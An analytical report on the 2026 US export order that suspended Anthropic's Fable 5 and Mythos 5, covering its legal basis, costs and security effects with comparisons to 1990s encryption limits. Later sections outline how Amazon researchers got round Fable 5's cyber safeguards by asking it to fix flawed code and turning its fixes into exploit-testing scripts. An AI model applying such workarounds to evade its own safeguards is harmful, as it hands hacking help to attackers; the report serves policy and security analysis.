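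A source close to Anthropic said that the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials first threatened export controls over that episode a couple of weeks before the June order. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency controls before the next model came out. So officials were already considering export controls when Amazon gave them a new reason to impose them.

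That next model was Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on June 9. It had the abilities of a Mythos model, with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It is unclear whether the government had cleared it. The administration and Britain's AI Security Institute had reviewed the model beforehand. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told officials about the planned release several times and that they had not objected. Anthropic later went further, saying it had explicit approval. Officials complained that the company had failed to "honor" the June 2 executive order, but the order's framework did not yet exist and would have been voluntary.

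### June 11 and 12

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way around some of the safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials that was about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy called Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

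Other reports differ on how the warning came about. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico story, cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering a government request for feedback. Axios' sources said at least five other companies also called senior officials. Amazon declined to discuss it.

The White House asked the NSA to check the finding. The agency replied that it believed someone could strip away Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026). Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and others met on Friday morning, and the administration then asked to speak to Amodei. In three calls, he spoke with about half a dozen senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.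 Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

The two sides disagree about what happened on those calls. Officials say they spent hours urging Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and work with them on the flaw. By their account, he asked for more time and information but would not commit to pulling the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision." A senior White House official described the export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." Amodei's refusal to take the model down over a known flaw baffled officials, who had heard him compare the dangers of his company's technology to a nuclear bomb.

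People close to Anthropic say the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to remove the models, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. One of them denied that any official had begged or even asked for cooperation.

The times fit parts of both accounts. A 90-minute deadline that started at 1 p.m. ended at 2:30, and the letter came almost three hours later, so officials did let the deadline pass before they acted. But if they wanted the model removed before any discussion of the flaw, Anthropic could reasonably have taken their request as an order. Most of the people who described the calls to reporters were anonymous, and nearly all had an interest in how the public judged them.

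Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gave a further explanation the next day, reporting that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish which group it was or how officials had learned of this. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

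### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic said that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique. The technique had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Government, private and in-house testers had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before release, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had never promised perfect safeguards. It planned to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to watch for successful ones and shut them down. For that purpose it had begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which customers disliked.

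David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the jailbreak in much graver terms, saying it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon," according to Rozenshtein. Officials released no technical evidence with the order, so outsiders could not test that claim. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response was out of proportion. Her assessment calls for some caution because Anthropic had given her the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross, according to the Miami Herald, but they did not need to have read the report to sign.

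Both sides may have been right about the facts, because Anthropic was assessing what Amazon's researchers had got out of the model, while officials were worried about what the safeguards were holding back. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of Mythos. On that view, it hardly mattered that the first people to get past the safeguards had found little of value.

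Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes an incremental-risk approach to export controls from a capability-based one. Under the first, officials ask how much a model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere. If it adds very little, a control costs American firms money and denies the adversary almost nothing. Under the second, a dangerous ability is enough to justify a control, because no government can take the ability back once it has spread. Hoefer thinks there is a serious case for both, but points out that the capability test is much easier to run, because judging incremental risk requires up-to-date knowledge of what every other model in the world can do, which officials may not have.

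Settling the dispute required evidence of whether a more determined attacker could have used the same gap to reach Mythos-level hacking. Amazon's demonstration alone could not show this. The NSA's finding might have, but Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

### The legal grounds

The order was lawful only if export law covered the models, officials had a ground for requiring a license, and giving someone access to a model counted as an export.

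American export regulations cover commodities, software and technology, and define technology roughly as the information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown believes that the Commerce Department had never before June 2026 applied this definition to a whole AI model, as distinct from the model's weights or source code. Lutnick did not identify any other item that people needed Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use.

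The is-informed letter imposed the license requirement at once. According to a copy that News Times quotes, Anthropic needed a license to send either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." The letter cited two legal grounds.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It also requires an interagency review and public notice before officials identify such a technology. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 asked whether his department had taken those steps and, if not, on what authority it had skipped them (Office of Rep. Liccardo).

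Section 744.22 of the export regulations has the narrower purpose of keeping American products away from military intelligence services in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS can tell a company that a specific export needs a license if there is an unacceptable risk of the item reaching one of those services. Mayer Brown thinks officials had some factual basis for seeing such a risk, given press reports of the models' hacking abilities. But Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

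Officials could defend the order's worldwide reach as a guard against diversion. Anthropic already barred users in China, so an order confined to the listed countries would have changed little, and the dispute over the Korean firm had shown how access might pass through a friendly country. This argument supports checks on foreign organizations with access to Mythos. It is weaker for a nurse in Denmark using Fable 5, and it does not explain why officials needed to cover every foreign person when they could have listed suspect customers.

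### Whether using a model over the internet is an export

When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, a server sends back an answer, but the user never receives the model. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a company's questions about a similar arrangement, renting out computing power over the internet. One question was whether the provider had to ask about its customers' nationality. According to BIS's later summary, the service fell outside the export regulations because the provider sent the user no commodity, software or technology. DeButts (2014), a lawyer who reviewed BIS's opinions, adds that the provider is not responsible for exports that its users make with the service. Export law therefore gave such a provider little reason to find out where its users came from.

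BIS issued further opinions in 2011 and 2014. The 2014 opinion concerned an online store whose customers ran software in the cloud and never downloaded it. Mayer Brown reads all three opinions as BIS's consistent position that remote use is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Companies have widely relied on the opinions, and BIS still had them on its website when it wrote to Anthropic.

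The rules on deemed exports, which cover releases to foreigners inside the United States, also favor Anthropic. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Chatting with a model reveals less, since the user does not have a copy of the program. But this comparison helps only with foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export.

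In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to the remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that existing law did not cover remote use. The bill is reasonable evidence of what House members believed, but legislators also pass bills to remove doubts, and a vote in one chamber in 2026 can't determine what Congress meant in 2018.

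The government's case depends on what it says Anthropic exported. Rozenshtein separates three possibilities, which would reach very different groups of people.

| What counts as the export | Who would need a license | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can get at them | Customers never receive the weights |
| Particular answers, such as help with building a cyberattack tool | Foreign users who receive those answers | Lutnick's letter did not mention answers |
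| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS's earlier opinions on cloud services |

The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. Controlling them would affect only Anthropic's staff, but Rozenshtein warns that this would include some of the researchers the company needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

The argument about answers is more promising for the government. If an answer contains the information needed to build or use a controlled hacking tool, it may be controlled technology, and Anthropic plainly releases it to the user. But that would justify blocking only those answers, which Fable 5's safeguards already tried to do. The argument would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the safeguards don't work, so the legal question depends on the disputed jailbreak.

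Commerce could also argue that giving access to a model amounts to handing it over, because a rival can distill the model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories do this to its models, so the company would find it awkward to deny the risk. Harvard Law Review doubts that the argument would succeed, since the possibility of reverse engineering does not turn object code into a deemed export.

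Legal opinion was mostly skeptical. Rozenshtein, the most favorable to the government, called its authority facially plausible, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter and had to infer its legal basis. Phillips-Robins (2026), who had the full text, concluded in *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* that there was no export to restrict. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground," partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. No judge decided the question. The customer that sued dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Judging by the published arguments, the government had a good claim to authority over the weights, a possible one over particular answers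 and a weak one over ordinary use, which is what the order mainly stopped.

### From foreign users to every user

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Lutnick did not order Anthropic to shut the models down. The company could have kept serving American users if it had been able to tell them from foreign ones.

The information an online service usually has about its users would not have shown whom the order covered. An internet address shows roughly where a computer is, but the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. A card from an American bank does not show its owner's citizenship. Even a foreign passport would not have proved that the order covered someone, because the rule exempts permanent residents. Anthropic would have had to collect and check identity documents from a vast number of people, and businesses that built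 products on Fable 5 would have had to do the same for their customers.

A fast, imperfect check would have been risky for Anthropic. Suppose a service has 50 million foreign users and screening that catches 99% of them. Half a million would still get through, and the government could treat each one's access as an unlicensed export. Anthropic had to weigh the penalties Lutnick had threatened against a shutdown it hoped would be short, and it turned off both models within five hours.

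Officials had spent Friday afternoon asking Anthropic to take the model down altogether, and that is what happened, so this was not the usual overcompliance, in which a company stops more than officials wanted. Export law gave them no direct way to order a shutdown, because serving an American at home is not an export. A nationality rule that Anthropic couldn't apply in time had the same effect. There is no public evidence that officials chose the rule for that reason, but they can hardly have seen the shutdown as unwanted.

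Other developers now had reason to prepare for the same problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls for checking users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans, but it would have to ask every chatbot user for proof of citizenship or residence.

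### The request and the order compared

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the result as a licensing regime, but "not the one anyone asked for."

| | Anthropic's request | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All large developers; limits on models already in use only in extreme cases | Two models from one company, closed to all foreign persons and in practice to everyone |
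| Test | Independent evaluation of four risks, for models above a compute threshold | The user's nationality |
| Speed | Six months to engage an evaluator, with provisional action in emergencies | In force on receipt, after a 90-minute demand by Anthropic's account |
| Procedure | A lawsuit by the agency over a listed violation, with fast court review | A letter without technical findings or a hearing |
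| Reversal | When the developer corrects the violation, or a court declines to uphold an emergency remedy | When Commerce decides, without published criteria |

The gap over how to reverse the order could have become the most damaging one. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic and many security specialists think no developer can currently build these. William Reinsch, who once ran the government's export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that there is never a permanent, foolproof fix. If Commerce had kept insisting on such guardrails, it might never have lifted the order, which lasted 18 days.

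The law that Anthropic wanted would probably not have let officials block Fable 5 on June 12. Amazon could not have served as the independent evaluator, because it is a major investor in the company. The NSA's opinion would not have been enough either if Congress had adopted the proposal to bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. The emergency provision required an imminent catastrophe, and officials would soon have had to defend that claim in court.

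Anthropic would have considered that outcome correct, since it thought the evidence was thin. The outcome also exposes a weakness in the proposal. Evaluators would rely heavily on risk reports that companies publish every six months, while people find new jailbreaks all the time, often after a model's release. Developers would have to tell the government about stolen model weights and certain kinds of harm within 15 days, but they would not have to report a new jailbreak that had not yet hurt anyone.

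## What the measures cost the companies

For most of the 1990s, the encryption rules limited what American software companies could sell abroad. The June 2026 order took two Anthropic models off the market for 18 days. Companies can add up what they paid lawyers and engineers to comply with such rules, but they find it much harder to tell which customers they lost because of them.

### Lost sales of encryption

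American computer firms earned 50 to 60 percent of their revenue from exports, according to Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997), and critics of the December 1996 rules predicted billions of dollars in lost sales. "We're going to be exporting jobs, not cryptography," said James Bidzos, president of RSA Data Security. The controls had also helped his company, because the 1992 agreement favored programs using two ciphers that RSA licensed.

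Congress requested the National Research Council's 1996 study, so no company had paid for its conclusions. The council thought the cost was hard to estimate with confidence, partly because people disagreed about what to count. It considered a cost of at least a few hundred million dollars a year plausible for the market the controls affected, and expected the figure to grow.

The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, published far larger cost estimates in 1998. *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998) gives a lower figure of at least $35 billion over five years. Erik Olbeter, the study's main author, called it the first systematic calculation by an organization outside the high-tech industry. *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh, 1998) gives an upper figure of $96 billion, or $140 billion with the cost of a key escrow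 system.

These figures come to between $7 billion and $19 billion a year before escrow, many times the council's minimum estimate. They are higher mainly because the institute also counted indirect losses. If security worries kept a company from moving to a cheaper computer network, for example, the institute counted the savings it missed. That calculation assumes the company would otherwise have moved, that encryption would have settled its worries, and that it could not buy a suitable product elsewhere. The more the total depends on such assumptions, the less useful it is as a measure of software companies' sales.

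The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* explains that the country loses only the gains from trade, which are usually a fraction of the lost sales, even when those sales are counted accurately. If a rule stops $100 million of exports and the same workers and equipment then make $90 million of other goods, the country is $10 million worse off. The service cites estimates of between $500 million and $14 billion for the recent cost of all American export controls. The institute's upper figure for encryption alone was more than $14 billion, but it included knock-on effects that the narrower measure excludes.

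The companies had a better reason to talk about lost sales. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so a software firm that loses a $100 sale loses nearly $100 of profit, while a machine maker that loses a sale saves the cost of the steel and labor.

Nobody can check the 1998 forecast against what happened, because it compared the existing rules with a world that had none. The rules also did not last the five years it covered, since officials promised in September 1999 to free most exports. Comparing sales before and after that change would not show what the rules cost, because technology spending slumped soon afterward. Surveys of companies can mislead too, because a salesperson who loses a contract may blame the export rules when the price was too high. They can also miss buyers who ruled out American products at the start, since those buyers never appear in the seller's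 records.

### Foreign encryption products

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 hardware and software products sold by companies in 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong ciphers. George Washington University's Cyberspace Policy Institute published the survey. The total was 149 higher than the December 1997 count by Trusted Information Systems, the security company whose president had testified against the export rules.

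The survey made it hard to argue that foreign customers had no alternatives, but it did not measure how many chose them. It counted a product from a two-person firm the same as a bestseller. The U.S. Department of Commerce argued in 2001 that a core group of leading companies still supplied much of the world's cryptography, which could be true even with many small foreign competitors.

The count also doesn't show that the controls created those competitors. In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the count long after the main limits ended and found 546 products from outside the United States. The surveys used different methods, so the lower number doesn't prove a decline. But other countries had plenty of capable programmers regardless of American export rules. In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, Wolfe (1998)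 argued that foreign products were already as good as American ones, citing strong ciphers developed abroad.

### Second versions and paperwork

Many companies avoided the expense of a second version by selling the weak one everywhere, which left their American customers with poorer security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the Clinton administration used export controls to influence the domestic market because most companies did not want to make two products.

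Looser rules still cost money to follow. FindLaw's *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products* describes regulations that defined familiar terms such as "publicly available" in long and convoluted language. A company might need a detailed factual investigation and a legal analysis of its product before its first export, and then had to file follow-up reports. Few managers would have the patience for this, so companies would hand the work to lawyers and export specialists. Microsoft could spread their fees over millions of copies, but a small firm had to recover them from a few hundred.

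### What screening costs a DNA maker

There is little public evidence on DNA makers' costs, and most of it comes from the makers' own comments to HHS. Their cost per order depends on how often the software flags an order, what a review costs and how many orders the fixed expenses are spread across.

A hypothetical large maker fills 200,000 orders a year at $200 each, and a small one fills 2,000 at the same price. If the software flags 2% of orders, nearly all of them harmless, and each review costs $50, the large maker pays $200,000 for 4,000 reviews, or 0.5% of its revenue. The small maker needs only 40 reviews, which would also cost 0.5% of its revenue if it could buy them one at a time. If it has to hire a biologist for $100,000 a year instead, screening costs a quarter of its revenue.

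So the burden on small firms depends largely on whether they can share reviewers. The November 2026 policy should help with the first step, since a supplier may use a screening service that NIST has verified instead of building its own. Someone still has to judge the matches and check the customers. The new 50-nucleotide standard may also add false alarms. If the share of flagged orders tripled to 6%, the large maker's review bill would rise to $600,000. The small maker's biologist would have 120 orders a year to review and would still be idle most of the time.

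False alarms also burden customers when they delay experiments. Makers that followed the voluntary rules lost out when the government suspended its framework in 2025, because they had paid to prepare for a rule meant to put pressure on their cheaper rivals. There is no published figure for how many orders moved to makers that didn't screen.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that Anthropic said the government had recalled a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people." Older Claude models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online, so not all of these people lost their AI service. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software had the most work to do.

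Greenberg Traurig advised such businesses to trace every sales tool, coding program and automated agent that could call the two models. That included indirect routes, such as a setting that switched automatically to the newest model or a fallback that nobody had checked since installation. They also needed to record when access stopped and what replaced it. Moving to another model could require new testing, a check of promises made to customers, or an extra review in a regulated industry. Companies with only American employees also lost the models and faced much of the same work.

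The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories at up to 70%, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers out of their own models. That conclusion is too strong, because many foreign-born engineers are exempt as American citizens or permanent residents. The order must have covered a smaller share, but Anthropic has not published the figure or said how much research the order delayed.

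The outage may have saved Anthropic some money at first. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* points out that AI companies usually lose money on their most powerful models at the start. Subscribers were to get two weeks of Fable 5 before paying extra to use it. Counting from the June 9 release, about 11 of the 18 days offline fell in that period.

### Revenue and the share sale

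Anthropic's accounts show no obvious harm from the order. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $11.56 billion for April to June and $16.96 billion for July to September. All 18 days fell in the earlier quarter, when revenue grew by 144%. Growth then slowed to 47%, and a reader who saw only the two percentages might attribute the slowdown to the order.

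Other explanations have better support. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions customers' dislike of several Claude models, strong competition from OpenAI, a possible summer lull and worries about Fable 5's data retention. Nolan adds that price cuts and contract discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to $5 billion of computing power under short-term contracts and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

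The order could still have cost Anthropic a lot of money without visibly affecting its revenue. The company took in about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If the outage had cut that by a tenth for 18 days, the loss would have been about $230 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. Anthropic's sales more than doubled in three months, and that growth could easily have hidden a loss of this size.

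Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for its share sale on June 1, 11 days before the order. Investors now had to consider whether its valuation of nearly $1 trillion accounted for the risk that the government could switch off its main product overnight, as Fortune (2026) put it. Reuters' *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* doubted that anyone could estimate that risk with no independent regulator or specific law to limit it.

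Anthropic listed the order among the risks in its prospectus and warned that similar actions could follow. The prospectus also mentioned possible "material revenue losses," but this referred to President Trump's February ban on federal use of Claude and the Pentagon's supply-chain label rather than to the order, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic also told investors that its views on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action," according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (2026).

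Fear of another shutdown did not keep investors away from Anthropic's IPO. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares in November at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78. It raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in June. The price might have been even higher without the order.

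### Chinese models before and after the order

On June 13, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, and advertised it as free of borders. A day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted one that offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Graylin and Rosenwasser regard all three announcements as responses to Washington. The order may have influenced their timing and slogans, but Z.ai must have started training its model before the order was issued.

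The best public record of what customers did next comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of competing models. It measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

| Week of June 2026 | All tokens (trillions) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens (trillions) | GLM's share | GLM's tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0% | 0 |
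| June 9–15 (Fable 5 out, then withdrawn) | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 0% | 0 |
| June 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.7% | 1.5 |
| June 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 6.7% | 2.1 |

Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell by three percentage points after the shutdown, mostly because total traffic grew. Its tokens fell by only about 0.4 trillion from the peak and stayed above the level of early June. GLM gained about 2.1 trillion tokens, so Anthropic's lost traffic could account for less than a fifth of that gain. New models also attract a burst of testing regardless of politics. If use of Fable 5 would otherwise have kept growing, the order reduced Anthropic's traffic by more than the visible fall, but the difference cannot be estimated from these figures.

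Use of Chinese models had been rising for months. According to Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, their share began climbing in March, from a small fraction of use to more than half. Fortune reported on June 16 that the four most-used models of the previous week were all Chinese, though Anthropic's models had gone offline only on the Friday evening of that week. By July, Chinese models held all five top places, according to Minevich (2026), in *The AI 'death zone' is here*. Gaining one more place during such a steep climb is weak evidence that the order drove customers to Chinese models.

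Estimates of the Chinese share also depend on what is counted. Graylin and Rosenwasser give roughly 61% of use among the top models, while Forkast gives 46.4% of all tokens, against 35.7% for American models. If Chinese tokens cost a tenth as much as American ones, a 60% share of tokens would be only 13% of spending. Low prices probably explain much of the growth, and developers who switched models in April to save money did so before the June order.

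OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because the service makes it easy to change models. Large companies that buy directly from Anthropic don't appear in OpenRouter's figures. By the end of September, about 250 customers had each spent over $10 million with Anthropic in the previous 12 months. That suggests customers weren't leaving in large numbers, although a 12-month total would be slow to show it if they were.

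### Trust and home-grown AI

Customers who stay can still depend less on a single supplier. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote, "You can't rely on something that could be switched off." Axios expected companies to divide their work among several AI suppliers and to hesitate over long contracts. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, thought the worry would extend to future models from OpenAI and Google, which would hurt Anthropic's rivals too. Forkast later reported that the government had limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 vetted organizations.

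Foreign politicians were blunter. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the order a wake-up call about depending on other countries' technology. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been testing the model when a foreign government switched it off. Europe and Canada were already looking for alternatives. The European Commission had proposed its technological sovereignty package earlier in June, and Canada released a strategy with similar aims in the week of the order. The order gave supporters of these plans a vivid example of the risk of relying on foreign technology, and may help them win larger budgets.

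A local AI system protects a buyer against losing access to an American model, but Reuters cites a McKinsey estimate that local systems can cost 10% to 30% more. For a buyer that expects to lose its American model for 18 days a year, the premium would be worth paying if each day of outage cost two to six times what the buyer normally spends on AI in a day. A hospital that has built its records system around one model might easily lose that much, but an office that can switch to an older Claude model during the outage would not. A government may pay the premium anyway, since it might fear a much longer cutoff in a dispute with Washington.

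### Who paid and who gained

The companies that asked for security measures were rarely the only ones harmed by them. American software firms lost some foreign sales and their customers got weaker encryption, while foreign competitors had a market that the strongest American products could not easily enter. Careful DNA makers paid for screening, and careless rivals could still undercut them for private customers. In June 2026 Anthropic lost 18 days of sales on a model it was still subsidizing. Its customers, who had not asked for any measures, had to repair their software at short notice and had no say in how Anthropic answered the government.

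Anthropic may also have gained, because officials advertised Fable 5's abilities by treating it as too dangerous for foreigners to use. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for cynics who regard the company's warnings as marketing, and the order gave those warnings an official endorsement. But customers who believe a model is exceptionally powerful may also expect the government to take it away again, and the November share price reflects both beliefs along with everything else investors thought about the company.

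## What the measures did for the security they were meant to protect

The companies' losses would be easier to justify if the measures had made people safer. That is hard to judge because failures are easier to document than successes. A control that works leaves little evidence, and the agencies that know most about its successes usually keep them secret.

### What the encryption limits bought

Officials wanted the export limits to give them more time. That was useful because an intelligence agency collects far more messages than its staff can read, and it has to open many of them quickly to learn which ones matter. A machine as fast as the one EFF built in 1998 would find a 40-bit key in about six seconds on average, so it could open roughly 14,000 messages a day. With 56-bit keys it would open one about every five days, and a hundred such machines would open only about 20 a day. An agency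 could search widely through traffic encrypted with 40-bit keys, but would have to pick its targets carefully if the keys were 56 bits long.

Delay was most useful against people who used whatever encryption came with their software, such as foreign companies, minor officials and careless criminals. It was least useful against hostile governments, which could design their own ciphers, and against anyone willing to buy one of the hundreds of foreign encryption products on sale by the late 1990s.

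Nobody outside the agencies can say how much intelligence the delay preserved. An agency that announces its successes warns its targets to change their ciphers, so the lack of public examples doesn't show that there were none. The best outside evidence comes from the National Research Council's 1996 study, whose committee members had no agency to defend. Thirteen of the 16 received classified briefings, and the committee recommended relaxing the controls progressively but not abolishing them. It did not publish an estimate of how much intelligence the controls had preserved. The examples that the House Intelligence Committee gave in 1997 involved spies, terrorists and drug traffickers who had obtained encryption despite the controls.

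### Export ciphers after the rules had gone

The export limits also left weak encryption in software for more than 15 years after officials relaxed them. When a browser connects to a website over HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, the two computers first agree on a cipher. In the 1990s an American website that wanted foreign visitors had to accept the weak ciphers in exported browsers. The export rules limited secret keys, which scramble the data, to 40 bits. They limited public keys, which the computers use to agree on a secret key, to 512 bits. This was also weak, because public keys must be much longer than secret keys to give the same protection.

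Once companies could export strong browsers, websites had little reason to accept the old ciphers. But removing them took effort and might have cut off a few visitors with old software. Three groups of researchers showed in 2015 and 2016 that leaving them in place was unsafe, though it had seemed harmless because modern browsers would choose something stronger.

The first flaw, FREAK, became public in March 2015. In *A Messy State of the Union*, Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues found that some popular browsers would accept a 512-bit export-grade key they had never asked for. An attacker who controlled part of the network could therefore force a modern browser to use 1990s-strength encryption. University of Michigan researchers scanned for the flaw and found that about 26% of all HTTPS servers were vulnerable. By then anyone could break a 512-bit key in a few hours with about $100 of rented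 computing power.

Two months later, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described Logjam, a similar flaw in a different method of agreeing on keys, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. Of the million most popular web domains, 8.4% were vulnerable. DROWN, which Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues announced in March 2016, exploited a 1995 protocol that browsers had long since abandoned but many servers still accepted. A third of all HTTPS servers were vulnerable. About half of those did not accept the old protocol themselves but shared a key with a server that did, so an outdated mail server could expose a website that had disabled the protocol.

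These percentages show how many servers an attacker could have targeted, not how many were attacked. The DROWN researchers had no reason to believe that anybody had used the flaw before they published it, and software makers quickly released fixes for all three flaws. Companies that kept obsolete ciphers in their products long after the law stopped requiring them deserve part of the blame. But without the export rules, few companies would have had a reason to build the weak versions. Officials had tried to preserve their access to foreign messages, but by 2015 a graduate student could have used the same weakness against American banks and shops.

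### Buyers outside the DNA rules

The American DNA rules created less new danger than the encryption limits did. They covered an estimated three-quarters of American buyers but prevented less than that share suggests, because someone who wants DNA for an attack is unlikely to seek the government funding that would bring them under the rules. The buyers left out include privately funded companies, laboratories that run on donations, individuals who buy for themselves, and foreign customers with no American funding.

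The funding condition does cover one real danger, an insider with a laboratory and a legitimate job. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. That attack did not require ordering DNA, but one by a similar insider might.

Independent tests have found that many providers filled orders that good screening should have stopped. Under the 2024 framework, a university buyer who relied on a provider's own statement of compliance might have been less careful than one who knew that nobody had checked. NIST's tests under the November 2026 policy should end that false reassurance.

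### What the June order kept out of reach

The officials' fear about Fable 5 rested on the fact that it shares an underlying model with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms this and explains that Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 too dangerous to sell to the public, so the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if the safeguards were easy to bypass, Fable 5 could pose the kind of risk that leads governments to intervene in other technologies. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get around the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

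Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order on these grounds in July. He told the House committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, which tests frontier models, was responsible for the assessment. The government has not published that assessment, so outsiders can judge only the flaw that Amazon reported.

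Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who read Amazon's report, describes the tests in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris argues that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

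Anthropic repeated the tests on other models. Its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but the security experts who signed the open letter to Commerce also said that other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the findings.

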